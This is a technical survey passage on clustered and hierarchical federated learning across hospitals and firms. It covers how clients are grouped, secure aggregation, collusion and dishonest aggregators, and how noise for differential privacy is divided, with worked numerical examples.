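*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) analyses this problem for organisations that train together and then sell to the same customers. In the paper's model, each organisation decides how much synthetic data to generate for training by weighing the benefit of a better model against the cost of computing and the loss from strengthening its competitors. More intense competition led organisations to generate less data and lowered their combined benefit. Paying those that contributed more increased both the amount of data and the combined benefit, though by different amounts in different tasks. The evidence comes from a mathematical model and public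 image collections, and the examples are hospitals and banks, so it supports the reasoning about factories only indirectly.

Kuo and colleagues found that federations tend to form among organisations of about the same size, because the member with the least data often gains the most from a shared model. Platforms and clients negotiated specific concerns case by case and did not actively use the payment schemes that researchers have proposed. A company that owns both a large plant and a small one can ignore the unequal gains. One interviewee suggested that two small competitors might also work together against a larger third.

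Suppliers are harder to assign to a cluster. A parts maker may belong to a car company's production network and share its machines and processes, but its data could reveal its defect rate or spare capacity to a customer about to negotiate a price. The car company also has reason to worry if the supplier serves a rival. Nguyen and colleagues describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues under which no organisation contributes to its competitors or to their supporters. Under this rule, a car company would have to leave a supplier it shares with a rival out of its cluster, even if the supplier's data would help.

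Plants with the same owner can still have conflicting interests. If head office plans to close one plant or give another a new production line, plant managers have reason to hide poor results. A factory that makes parts for several customers may also have promised each of them confidentiality, and *MYSTIKO* would treat each customer's project as a separate administrative domain.

### Country, regulator, distance and software

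System designers also group clients with no common owner. Rangwala and colleagues describe clinical sites that report through a national coordinator and banks that report through a body in their own country. *WW-FL* (2023) suggests clusters based on EU member states for smart electricity meter data. Countries seldom contribute equal numbers of sites. In one structure that Rangwala and colleagues analyse, six countries contribute 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 sites.

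Grouping institutions by country is convenient because they often have the same regulator, but this is not true everywhere. Some of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said that differing state laws made collaboration difficult even within the United States. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) discusses two health federations whose data falls under statutes such as HIPAA in the United States and separate federal and Ontario laws in Canada. Because sites can change their own security policies but cannot waive a statute, a shared regulator may be a firmer basis for a cluster than a shared owner.

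Hospitals can be clustered for practical reasons, such as distance and equipment. *Cluster Based Secure Multi-Party Computation in Federated Learning for Histopathology Images* (Hosseini, Sikaroudi and colleagues, 2022) suggests grouping hospitals that are close together or use the same communication protocols. Hospitals with different hardware finish training at different times, and the researchers suggest forming clusters of different sizes to reduce the resulting communication overhead.

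Compatible software can also connect hospitals with different owners. TechTarget's *Market Leader EHR Implementation Increases Patient Data Exchange* reports on a study of 3,076 American hospitals between 2011 and 2016. After a hospital changed its record vendor, the proportion of patients it shared with out-of-network hospitals using the new vendor rose by 4 to 19 per cent, depending on the statistical model. Such ties can make data formats easier to match, but they also mean that several clients may hold records of the same patient. The privacy analysis by Rangwala and colleagues, however, assumes that no two clients hold the same record.

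### Clusters that exist before training

A hospital system exists whether or not its members train a model together, but designers create some other clusters solely for training. *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems* (2021) lists the "client cluster" as a standard design in which a central server groups devices by their computing resources, data, features or location. This grouping is meant to improve the model or speed up training, and the members need not know one another.

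A designed cluster may have little to do with organisations. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, treated six medical data sources as hospitals and divided them at random into two clusters of three. Each hospital splits its trained model into portions, keeps one and sends the rest to the other members of its cluster. Each then adds up the portions it holds and sends the total to the server, which can recover the average model but not any individual hospital's model.

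The method still requires some trust between members. Each portion is the hospital's whole list of parameters multiplied by a single random fraction, so the recipient learns the ratio between any two parameters. The recipient also knows the shared starting model, and could use it to estimate the fraction and then the parameters themselves. Secure aggregation avoids this weakness because its random masks change every parameter independently. Strangers in a designed cluster need this protection more than colleagues who already have contracts and answer to a common employer.

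A designer can redraw an imposed cluster between rounds but cannot change an organisation's boundaries. Someone still has to choose which existing boundary to use. Suppose the nine sites of the fictional federation are all in one country, and A5 and the municipal clinic use system B's record software.

| Basis for grouping | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Owner | A1–A5; B1–B3; the clinic |
| IT department | A1–A4; A5; B1–B3; the clinic |
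| Record software | A1–A4; A5, B1–B3 and the clinic |
| Country | All nine sites |

All four groupings existed before training, and they place clinic A5 differently. In the first two, A5 is alone, so a regional aggregator would have no other update to average with A5's.

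## Clusters by organisation and clusters by data

Hospitals with the same owner can have very different patients, and a model averaged across those hospitals may fit none of them well. In the length-of-stay example, the shared model predicts 7.6 days for everyone, although patients stay an average of four days at hospital A, six at B and nine at C. If A and B trained one model and C trained its own, the A–B model would predict 5.5 days and C's would predict 9. The error would fall from 3.6 days to 1.5 at A, from 1.6 to 0.5 at B, and from 1.4 to zero at C.

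A and B would then be a statistical cluster, a group of clients with similar data or similar models fitted to that data. Clustered federated learning trains a separate model for each such group. The aggregator cannot inspect the data, so it has to infer the groups from what the clients send.

### Splitting clients by the direction of their updates

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) uses the fact that a shared model can stop changing while it still fits none of the clients. If the model predicts 7.6 days and the step size is 0.5, the next update would be −1.8 for A, −0.8 for B and +0.7 for C. Weighted by patient numbers, these updates cancel out and the model doesn't change, but their signs still show that A and B need a lower prediction and C a higher one.

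Real updates have many parameters, so the method compares their directions using cosine similarity. For two updates $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$, this is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j \rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|} .$$

The numerator multiplies the updates parameter by parameter and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their size. The value is 1 for updates that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The procedure is as follows:

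1. All clients train one model by federated averaging until the average update is close to zero.
2. The server checks the size of each client's own update. If all are small, one model suits everyone and the procedure ends.
3. If any update is still large, the server computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. It divides the clients into two groups so that the highest similarity between members of different groups is as low as possible.
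5. It accepts the division only if that similarity is low enough, given how noisy it expects the updates to be.
6. Each group trains on from the shared model, and the server repeats the procedure within each group.

In the example, A and B have a similarity of 1 with each other and −1 with C. If an update counts as large when its magnitude is above 1, A's update of −1.8 triggers the split. The model for A and B then settles at 5.5, where their updates are −0.75 and +0.25, so the procedure stops. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have separated A and B too. The number of clusters therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

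The check in step 2 keeps together clients that can share a model even though their data differ. Sattler and colleagues gave one client the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and another the digits 5 to 9, and both clients' updates shrank towards zero. When two clients labelled the same digits differently, their updates stayed large. Splitting the first pair would have deprived each client of the other's examples for no benefit. If the separate models turn out worse, a federation can also return to the single model, which it has already trained.

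The method needs little data when the groups are distinct. In tests with 20 clients in four groups, where each group had a different pair of labels swapped, 20 images per client were enough for a correct first split on handwritten digits. A harder set of colour photographs needed about 500 per client. Differences between hospitals are seldom as clear as those between the test groups.

### Letting each client choose its model

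Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, leave the choice of cluster to the client. In their Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), the designer decides on the number of clusters $k$ beforehand, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends $k$ models to the clients taking part.
2. Client $i$ measures the error $F_i$ of each model on its own data and picks the one with the lowest, $\hat{j} = \arg\min_j F_i(\theta_j)$, where $\theta_j$ stands for the parameters of model $j$.
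3. The client trains that model and returns it with the number of the cluster it picked.
4. The server averages the models that came back for each cluster.

Suppose the three hospitals receive one model that predicts 5 days and another that predicts 8. A and B pick the first, and C picks the second. After one local step and an average weighted by patients, the models predict 5.25 and 8.5, and with further rounds they approach 5.5 and 9. If the models had started at 10 and 20, all three hospitals would have picked the one at 10. That model would have moved to 7.6, and no hospital would ever have trained the other.

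Ghosh and colleagues proved that IFCA converges quickly if each model starts close enough to its cluster's true parameters. In their simplest case, close enough means within a quarter of the distance between the true parameters of the two closest clusters. In practice, they tried several random starts. They tested the algorithm on images they had rotated, with each angle forming a cluster.

| Test | IFCA | One model for all | Each client alone |
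|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four angles, 50 images per client | 94.2% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Digits, four angles, 200 images per client | 95.3% | 89.7% | 80.1% |
| Photographs, two angles, 500 images per client | 81.5% | 77.9% | 34.0% |

Clients benefited from a specialised model, but far more from having any partners. The clusters were also artificial. Ghosh and colleagues mention a test of a similar algorithm on handwriting from many people, in which clustering did better than the single model but worse than several other methods. They suggest that the handwriting data may not have clear clusters.

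### Clustering once

Later methods try to find the groups in a single step, preferably without having to guess the number of groups. In *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning*, Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2024) compute the cosine distances between all the clients' updates in each round and combine them into one number, the "clustering temperature". A change in this number triggers a standard clustering algorithm early in training. The paper's text describes the trigger as a fall in temperature, but its pseudocode acts on a rise.

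Zuziak and colleagues tested early clustering with 15 and 30 clients on three image collections. With the best clustering algorithm, agreement with the true groups was about 0.95 for digits and 0.80 for photographs, where 1 is perfect. In one of the photograph tests, the clients' average F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.42 with a single model to 0.65 with clustering. Sattler and colleagues' method often found too few clusters, and with 15 clients and photographs it found none. But the comparison favours early clustering, because Zuziak and colleagues averaged the scores over every round, while Sattler's method waits for the shared model to settle before clustering. They also tried only a limited range of thresholds for Sattler's method.

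Zhang, Williams and Toni (2025), in *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, compare clients' data more directly. Each pair of clients exchanges the part of its model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Each client runs its own images through both versions, scrambles the results with a random projection that the server does not know, and sends them to the server. The server measures the distance between the two sets of numbers and groups the clients if it is small from both sides. A client can refuse to join another's cluster. The number of exchanges grows with the square of the number of clients (nine sites form 36 pairs), so the method suits organisations better than phones. Clustering added about 9 per cent to the running time. The method assumes that the clients trust the server.

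In *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), each client sends the server a short statistical summary of its data. It reduces each record to a few numbers, ten in the paper's example, and calculates their average and spread for all its records and for each label. The server groups clients with similar summaries and gives any outlier its own cluster. A site that joins after training and has no labelled data can find its nearest cluster from the part of the summary that does not use labels.

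For such newcomers, FLUX beat the best competing method by an average of 7.8 percentage points on digits, 11.9 on pictures of clothing, and 2.2 and 1.5 on two sets of photographs. The gap was wider on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where FLUX scored 78.6, the best older clustering method 61.6 and federated averaging 56.1. Guessing would score 50. On real-world data, most of the older methods produced a single model for everyone. The CheXpert X-rays all come from one institution, Stanford, so the test cannot show whether clusters of similar data follow the boundaries between hospital owners.

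### Whether similar data follow ownership

A direct test would be to cluster hospitals with known owners by their data and count how often those clusters match the grouping by owner. The closest studies each cover only part of this test.

Many of them use eICU, a public database of more than 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. *Patient Clustering Improves Efficiency of Federated Machine Learning* (Huang and Liu, 2019) grouped eICU patients into communities and trained one model for each. The communities reflected similar diagnoses and locations. According to *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), the method covered 50 hospitals and predicted deaths and length of stay better than plain federated averaging. The link with location somewhat supports regional clusters. But one hospital's patients can belong to several communities,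 so grouping whole hospitals by owner could not reproduce these clusters. Researchers also can't check who owns the hospitals, because eICU identifies them only by number.

Location is also an imperfect guide to which hospitals have similar data. *Federated Learning in Multi-Center Critical Care Research* (2022) notes that intensive-care units in neighbouring hospitals can have different equipment and so record different measurements. The paper gives this as a reason to expect differences, but did not measure how common they are.

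Hospitals with one owner appear to benefit from training together. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* describes a project in which five hospitals in one health system predicted which COVID-19 patients would die within seven days. The federated models did better than models each hospital trained alone. Partners from other systems might have helped as much or more, since a separate project with 31 eICU hospitals used plain federated averaging and came close to the accuracy of training on pooled data.

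The best test of clustering on real institutions is *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien, 2024). It used about 1,200 brain scans from 23 institutions to compare methods that train one model for all, one for each institution and one for each cluster. Federated averaging, which trains one model for all, already performed very well. Some methods of each type improved on it slightly and may reduce the model's bias towards the most common kind of data. This suggests that, at least for this task, differences between institutions matter less than the experiments with rotated images and swapped labels imply.

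Scanners can make two hospitals' data differ, but grouping hospitals by scanner manufacturer can still put unlike data in the same cluster. *Multi-site fMRI Analysis Using Privacy-preserving Federated Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2020) compared brain scans from New York University and the University of Utah. Both sites used Siemens scanners of the same field strength, but their data had different distributions. The sites used different scanner models and gave participants different instructions.

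*Industrial Federated Learning* (Hiessl, Schall and colleagues, 2020) proposes a Siemens design that groups learning tasks into "cohorts" with sufficiently similar data. A cohort can include machines that belong to different business partners. For example, a pump in a cold warehouse may have more in common with another company's pump in similar conditions than with its owner's pump beside a furnace. The system keeps re-evaluating the cohorts because machines differ in type, workload and surroundings, and learning from a dissimilar machine can make a model worse.

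*Evaluation of Hyperparameter-Optimization Approaches in an Industrial Federated Learning System* (2021) describes a system in which clients exchange knowledge only within a cohort. The system's developers expect the result to be close to that of training on the cohort's pooled data. But a cohort that spans several companies has no common owner to pay for preparing the data.

### Same system or same scanner

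Suppose hospitals A1 and A2 belong to system A, and B1 and B2 to system B. A1 and B1 use scanner X, while A2 and B2 use scanner Y. The hospitals want to learn the normal brightness of healthy tissue so that software can flag unusual scans. The true average brightness is 100 on scanner X and 104 on scanner Y.

Each hospital has scans of 100 patients, and the readings have a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error of a hospital's own average is 20² ÷ 100 = 4. Averaging two hospitals halves this to 2, and averaging four reduces it to 1. But an average across both scanners has an expected value of 102, which is off by 2 for every hospital and adds 2² = 4 to the error. The last column repeats the calculation for scanners that differ by only 1.

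| Who trains with A1 | Error if scanners differ by 4 | Error if scanners differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 |
| A2 (same system) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 |
| B1 (same scanner) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| All four hospitals | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

When the scanners are very different, A1 does best training with B1, and training with its sister hospital is worse than training alone. All the hospitals should train together if their scanners are similar, since dividing them by scanner wastes data. The brain-tumour results look more like the case with similar scanners.

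A1, however, has more reason to trust A2 than B1. A1 and A2 can start under system A's agreement to let its research office see updates. A1 and B1 would need a contract and an aggregator that both accept. Even then, each could work out the other's updates because they would be the only two members.

System A's regional aggregator could not solve this by combining updates before they leave the system. A1's update belongs in the model for scanner X and A2's in the model for scanner Y, so the aggregator would have to forward each one separately. If three of system A's five hospitals had scanner X and two had scanner Y, it could average each group's updates, but this would hide each hospital's update less well than an average of all five. Dividing sites more finely by data leaves fewer updates to average within each organisational cluster, so each site's update is less well hidden.

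A designer can avoid the conflict by correcting for differences between scanners. *FedHarmony* (2022) removes these differences while training a model on brain scans from several sites, and requires little extra sharing of information. *Multi-institutional Collaborations for Improving Deep Learning-based Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (2021) takes a similar approach. The internal features of its scans fell into four separate clusters, and it trains one network to bring these together instead of training four models. If the correction works, A1 and A2 can share a model.

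Alternatively, all the hospitals can train one model and each can then adjust its copy on its own data, which Manthe and colleagues describe as quite effective. The federation can then choose its aggregators entirely by trust. In the FLUX tests, a personalised method called APFL scored 44.7 per cent on one of the photograph sets, against 38.6 for FLUX, for clients that had taken part in training. On the chest X-rays, FLUX scored 79.4 per cent and APFL 72.3. Adjusting a copy requires labelled data, which a new site may not have.

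### What an assignment gives away

Everyone knows that A1 belongs to system A, so putting it in system A's cluster reveals nothing new, but assigning a site to a cluster by its data can reveal something about its patients. If one cluster consists of hospitals that treat many overdoses, assigning the municipal clinic to it suggests that the clinic does too. With two clusters, a single assignment can reveal only one yes-or-no fact, but that fact may be sensitive. A change of cluster between rounds may also show that the clinic's patients have changed. Differential privacy for individual patients does not prevent this kind of property inference.

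The methods differ in how much else they disclose. An IFCA client reports its choice to the server in every round. A FLUX client sends a summary for each label, which may show the server what patients with each diagnosis look like at that site. Fenoglio and colleagues say adding differential privacy to the summaries does not reduce accuracy. Sattler's method needs the individual updates, or at least their directions, so the server cannot simply use secure aggregation. Sattler and colleagues suggest that all clients shuffle their parameters in the same secret order, which leaves the similarities unchanged. The server then cannot tell which number belongs to which parameter, but it still learns which clients are alike.

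The risk is greatest for a site that is alone in its cluster. In the length-of-stay example, hospital C's cluster model settles at 9 days, which is C's average stay. Secure aggregation cannot hide C's update, because the sum of one update is the update itself. In IFCA, the server sends every cluster's model to every participant, so A and B would also receive C's model. Zuziak and colleagues warn that single-client clusters can create a substantial privacy risk because their models fit one client's data too closely. FLUX deliberately creates such clusters for outliers, and a hospital with unusual patients may have the greatest need for privacy. C also gets nothing from the federation after the split, because its model uses no other hospital's data.

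A minimum cluster size would prevent this. C would then have to join A and B and accept a worse prediction, or leave and train alone without sending its updates to anyone.

### Hiding the assignment

*FLIPS* (Bhope, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) runs the clustering inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Each client can have an attestation server confirm that this area is genuine before sending the number of records it has for each label through an encrypted channel. The software inside groups clients with similar counts and deletes the information when training ends.

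Clustering 200 clients took 105.4 milliseconds inside the protected area and 100.5 outside it, so the protection added only about 5 per cent to the computing time. The clients have to trust the processor's maker and the attestation server instead of the aggregator's operator. Bhope and colleagues say that competitors could exploit the label counts, and that a client might lie about its counts to get into a smaller cluster. FLIPS therefore does not tell clients which cluster they are in.

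This secrecy is possible because FLIPS trains only one model. It uses the clusters to choose a varied set of participants for each round, which raised accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points in tests. Hospitals in a small federation usually all take part in every round, so they do not need this selection. They could still use the protected clustering to train a model for each cluster, but any two hospitals could then compare their models and find out whether they were in the same cluster.

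*EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let the server add up each cluster's updates without learning which clients belong to it. The method resembles a form with one box per cluster. Each client writes its update in its own cluster's box and zero in the others, then masks the whole form. In the secure-aggregation example, with A and B in one cluster and C in another, the forms before masking would be (500, 0), (4,500, 0) and (0, 18,000). The server sees only the total, (5,000, 18,000).

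Each client has to send the whole form, so the data it sends grows roughly in proportion to the number of clusters, and its computation grows with the square of that number. Four clusters mean about four times the data and 16 times the computation of one. A separate key distribution centre creates all the keys, and it could unmask the forms if it worked with the server. The server also needs a small, clean public dataset to recognise corrupted updates, and such a dataset may be hard to find for a rare disease.

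In return, the scheme matched IFCA's accuracy in ordinary training and was much more accurate under attack. In one test, when 40 per cent of clients trained on deliberately wrong labels, it reached 65 per cent accuracy and IFCA reached 38 per cent. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) proposes another way to combine clustering with encryption, based on descriptive information about the clients.

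A cluster's model can still reveal information about its members when their identities are hidden. The 18,000 in the second box is hospital C's value alone, and anyone who knows that C has unusually long stays can guess whose it is.

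## What members of a cluster must trust each other and the aggregator to do

Hospital C's long stays showed in its model because it had a cluster to itself. Other members would have hidden them better, provided that those members and the aggregator behaved as expected. Sites that share a regional aggregator usually make five assumptions:

1. The aggregator follows the protocol. It adds up the updates correctly, tells the truth about who took part and returns the real result.
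2. The aggregator does not study what it sees.
3. No member colludes with the aggregator or with other members to work out someone else's update.
4. Every member sends an honest update, computed on real data.
5. The members know who belongs to the cluster, and the list stays the same from round to round.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. System A's research office might average five updates correctly but also inspect each one, and an IT department might let an intruder in without ever looking at an update itself. *SoK* (2024), a survey of methods for verifying cross-silo training, assumes that participants care about their reputation and cheat only when others cannot detect it. This assumption may hold for a hospital's managers, but it does not hold for an intruder, who has no reputation to lose when using the hospital's account.

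### What each party sees

Suppose that in the nine-site federation, system A's research office aggregates the updates of A1 to A5, and the IT department at system B's parent company aggregates those of B1 to B3. The clinic belongs to no cluster and sends its updates directly to the outside company's central server.

Rangwala and colleagues point out that what an aggregator can see under secure aggregation depends on where the masks cancel. If sites share masks only within their cluster, the regional aggregator sees the cluster's total, but if all nine sites share masks, nobody sees a total until the central server has combined all nine sites' updates.

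| Observer | No secure aggregation | Masks within each cluster | Masks across all nine sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow member, such as B2 | Its own update and the shared model | The same | The same |
| System B's regional aggregator | The updates of B1, B2 and B3 | Their total | Masked numbers |
| Central aggregator | A's total, B's total and the clinic's update | The same | The total for all nine |
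| Recipient of the final model | The final model | The same | The same |

Masks within clusters do not protect the clinic's update, because the clinic has no partner to share them with. Masks across all nine sites would hide its update among eight others, but they would also stop system B from building its own regional model, because B's aggregator could no longer read the total for B1 to B3.

A fellow member sometimes sees more than the table shows. In *Differentially-Private Multi-Tier Federated Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), regional aggregators send their averages back to their members between central rounds, so B2 would also learn its own cluster's average.

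Secure aggregation does not limit what members can learn from the trained model. *DHSA* (2022) notes that in cross-silo training, the participating organisations typically all receive the model. Each can then examine it for as long as it likes, and only added noise limits what it can find.

### Clusters of one and two

Suppose patients stay an average of five days at B1, seven at B2 and six at B3. Training starts at 3 with a step size of 0.5, as before, so the three updates are +1.0, +2.0 and +1.5. The hospitals have equal numbers of patients, so their aggregator can simply add the updates.

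If B3's ethics approval lapses, the aggregator returns a total of 3.0 for the remaining two hospitals. B1 can subtract its own 1.0 to get B2's update, 2.0, and use that to calculate B2's average stay of seven days. B2 can do the same to B1. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this, because each hospital needs only the correct total and its own update. If B2 leaves as well, the total is B1's update.

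With all three hospitals present, B1 can subtract its own update from the total of 4.5 to get 3.5, the combined figure for B2 and B3. From this, B1 can work out that the other two have an average stay of 6.5 days, but not how they differ. If B2 also gives B1 its update, B1 can subtract that too, leaving 1.5, and work out B3's figure of six days.

In a cluster of any size, if all members but one pool their updates and know the total, they can work out the last member's update. *DHSA* is therefore designed to protect clients when the server colludes with all but two of them, which is the most collusion that a method revealing an exact total can protect against. Even then, the colluders learn the sum of the two remaining updates.

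B1 needs the cluster's total for this, and an aggregator that only passes totals upwards would not share it with B1. B1 would then need help from the regional or central aggregator, so designers usually consider collusion between members and aggregators.

### Collusion through a shared IT department

Collusion in system B does not require a secret agreement. If its shared IT department also runs the regional aggregator, the staff can access the secret keys of all three hospitals and remove every mask. Secure aggregation would protect the updates from an outside company but not from this department. The hospitals may not mind, since the staff can already open the patient records, but they would be doing the extra work of masking without hiding anything from the aggregator.

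Researchers have designed protocols in which the regional aggregators learn nothing at all. In the scheme by Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, the masks cancel only when the central server adds up the regional totals. The server learns the grand total and nothing more, even if a limited number of sites collude with it. For $U$ clusters of $V$ sites each, the paper proves that no scheme can protect against both kinds of aggregator once the number of colluders reaches

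$$(U-1)V .$$

For nine sites in three equal clusters, the limit is six colluding sites, because six could be all the sites outside one cluster. Together with that cluster's regional aggregator, they could reconstruct the grand total, subtract their own updates and obtain the cluster's total, which the aggregator is not supposed to know. The scheme also needs a trusted third party to create and distribute the keys.

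Members may want different levels of protection. *Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Security Constraints and Arbitrary User Collusion* (2025) lets designers specify which updates to protect and against which groups of colluders. In an example with three regional aggregators and two clients each, one client asks for no protection and sends its update without a mask. The scheme still protects a client in the first cluster when its aggregator colludes with three other clients. A federation could use this to let system A's research office read the updates of its hospitals, which have agreed to this, while hiding everyone else's.

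Regional aggregators can also collude with one another, for instance if one cloud provider hosts several of them. *On hierarchical secure aggregation against relay and user collusion* (2025) addresses this case by having each client send masked, coded pieces of its update to several regional aggregators. This arrangement differs from the usual organisational cluster, where each hospital reports to one head office.

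### Aggregators that lie

An aggregator that breaks the protocol can lie about which members dropped out. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a more thorough deception. If all messages between members pass through the aggregator, it can invent the other members. A hospital then shares every mask with an invented member, and the aggregator can remove them all. Hospitals can defend themselves better than phone users can, because they know one another by name and can compare keys without going through the aggregator.

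In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) built protection against a dishonest server into a system for recordings of brain activity. Clients sign statements about who is taking part, acknowledge one another's messages and check that the server has sent them all consistent information. A separate "auxiliary notary" helps them check the total.

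In a simplified version of the notary's check, the notary publishes a random multiplier, say 7, and each hospital sends it a tag, which is the hospital's update times 7. The tags for B1, B2 and B3 are 7, 14 and 10.5, and the notary announces their sum, 31.5. If the aggregator returns the correct total, 4.5, the hospitals find that 7 × 4.5 is also 31.5. If it returns 6.0, they get 42 and know that something is wrong. With a single parameter, the notary could divide each tag by 7 and recover the update. In a real model, a tag combines all the parameters into one number, which reveals far less, but the members still have to trust the notary with that number.

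Rajabi and Toorani tested their system with 10, 40 and 70 simulated clients. Training still worked with the protections on, but the safeguards against a malicious server added computation, messages and time to each round. The version for an honest-but-curious server had the lowest overhead. A hospital system that already trusts its head office to run the protocol could reasonably choose that version.

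The system also has an optional step for finding duplicate patient records, which the researchers could not test because their data had no usable identifiers. Hospitals encode identifiers with a key they all share and send the codes to the server. If even one hospital gave the server the key, the server could encode a list of names and look for matches.

### When a member leaves

Hospitals seldom join or leave during training, and some protocols take advantage of this. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* (2023) relies on a stable set of participants to reduce the overhead of creating new keys for every round.

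Changes in membership can reveal a client's update even when every round is secure on its own. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) shows that an honest-but-curious server may reconstruct one client's model by combining the totals from several rounds with a record of who took part in each.

Suppose all nine sites share masks and the model has settled, so their updates add up to zero in round 40. The municipal clinic's ethics approval then expires. The model did not change in round 40, so the other eight sites send the same updates in round 41, which add up to −1.3. The clinic's update must therefore have been +1.3, which at a step size of 0.5 means that its patients stay 2.6 days longer than the model predicts.

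Software that removes a site as soon as its approval lapses, as FLA³ does, would create this situation. The clinic cannot stay without permission, so the federation would have to end the run, remove other sites at the same time or rely on noise.

### Who adds the noise

Noise can protect an update from an aggregator that members do not trust, but the less they trust the aggregators, the more noise ends up in the model. Suppose hiding one site's contribution takes noise with a standard deviation of 1. Independent noise terms partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of terms.

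| Who adds noise | Number of noises | Standard deviation in the nine-site total | Who sees updates without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site | 9 | 3.0 | Nobody else |
| The two regional aggregators, and the clinic for itself | 3 | 1.7 | Each regional aggregator sees its own members' updates |
| The central aggregator | 1 | 1.0 | Regional aggregators see their members' updates, and the central aggregator sees the clinic's |

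Adding the noise at the regional aggregators instead of at the sites nearly halves it. But system A's hospitals must then trust the research office to keep their updates confidential and to add the noise it promised.

Chen and colleagues allow this only when the regional aggregator is trusted, which means that every member trusts it. In a hierarchy with more layers, every aggregator below it must also be trusted. If A5 objected to the research office, all five of system A's hospitals would have to add their own noise.

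The experiments simulated 50 devices in ten groups, with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ for individual records. The table shows how much accuracy improved when half of the regional aggregators were trusted, compared with when every device added its own noise.

| Image collection | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 5% |
| Clothing | 5% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 13% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 16% |

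When all regional aggregators were trusted, accuracy came within 4 per cent of that achieved by training without noise. These gains show the benefit of trusting an aggregator when members have good reason to do so. The simulation specified which aggregators were trusted, so it does not measure how often a real head office would deserve that trust. It also assumed that nobody tampers with updates.

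For some problems, noise at every site makes a good result impossible. Zhang, Nakada and Zhang (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, study the task of estimating averages for many measurements when only a few of them matter. If $m$ sites hold $n$ records each and do not trust the server, the best achievable error grows in proportion to

$$\frac{s\,d}{m\,n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of measurements and $s$ the number that matter. Going from 100 measurements to 10,000 multiplies the error by 100, even if the same ten matter. The paper's alternative is a trusted server, such as a non-profit institute to which hospitals report. That server still has to add noise to whatever it sends back, because the hospitals do not trust one another with their patients' data.

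### Sharing the noise

Members can each add less noise if they also use secure aggregation. In *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020), each site adds only a fraction of the noise needed to protect its own update. Secure aggregation prevents anyone from seeing that update alone, and the total contains enough noise.

Colluding members know their own noise and can subtract it, so the others have to add more. If the total needs noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and up to $T$ of the $N$ members may collude, each must add noise with a variance of at least

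$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N-T-1} .$$

With nine sites, a required noise variance of 1 and no colluders, each site adds noise with variance 1/8. The total noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.06, compared with 1 for a trusted central aggregator. Allowing for three colluders raises it to 1.34. Allowing for seven raises it to 3, the same as if each site added all the required noise itself.

A small cluster can allow for few colluders before each member has to add the full amount of noise. If B1, B2 and B3 split the noise only among themselves, allowing for one colluder is enough to require this. If more members collude than the federation planned for, the privacy guarantee weakens gradually. The method protects privacy against malicious members, but Heikkilä and colleagues promise an accurate model only if nobody poisons the training.

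### Elected aggregators

In 2020, Wainakh and colleagues suggested adding noise at a middle layer. People could form groups with others they trust and add less noise of their own, while the group's server added noise before passing anything on. They expected attackers to struggle to get into such groups. Their paper discusses the idea without experiments, and its argument does not cover a member who turns dishonest after joining or whose computer an attacker takes over.

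Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm in 2022, which they called hierarchical differential privacy. They divide clients into zones, each with a "super-node" as its aggregator. A round works like this:

1. The algorithm picks some of the clients in each zone at random.
2. Each picked client trains the model and shrinks its update if it exceeds a fixed size, which limits how much noise is necessary.
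3. The super-node averages the updates and adds noise, in an amount that depends on how many clients took part in its zone.
4. The central aggregator averages the results from all zones and updates the shared model.

They compared this with noise from every client and noise from the central aggregator, using 100 clients per round and ten zones. Accuracy was close to that with central noise on all three image collections and higher than with noise from every client. The values of $\varepsilon$, measured at the central aggregator, were between those for the two alternatives.

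| Where the noise was added | $\varepsilon$, handwritten digits | $\varepsilon$, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 0.30 | 2.48 |
| Super-nodes | 0.96 | 7.48 |
| Central aggregator | 3.06 | 24.80 |

These differences largely follow from the formula for combining noise. If ten super-nodes each add noise for a given $\varepsilon$, the combined noise divides that $\varepsilon$ by the square root of ten. The $\varepsilon$ values for photographs are so high that the formal guarantee is weak. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

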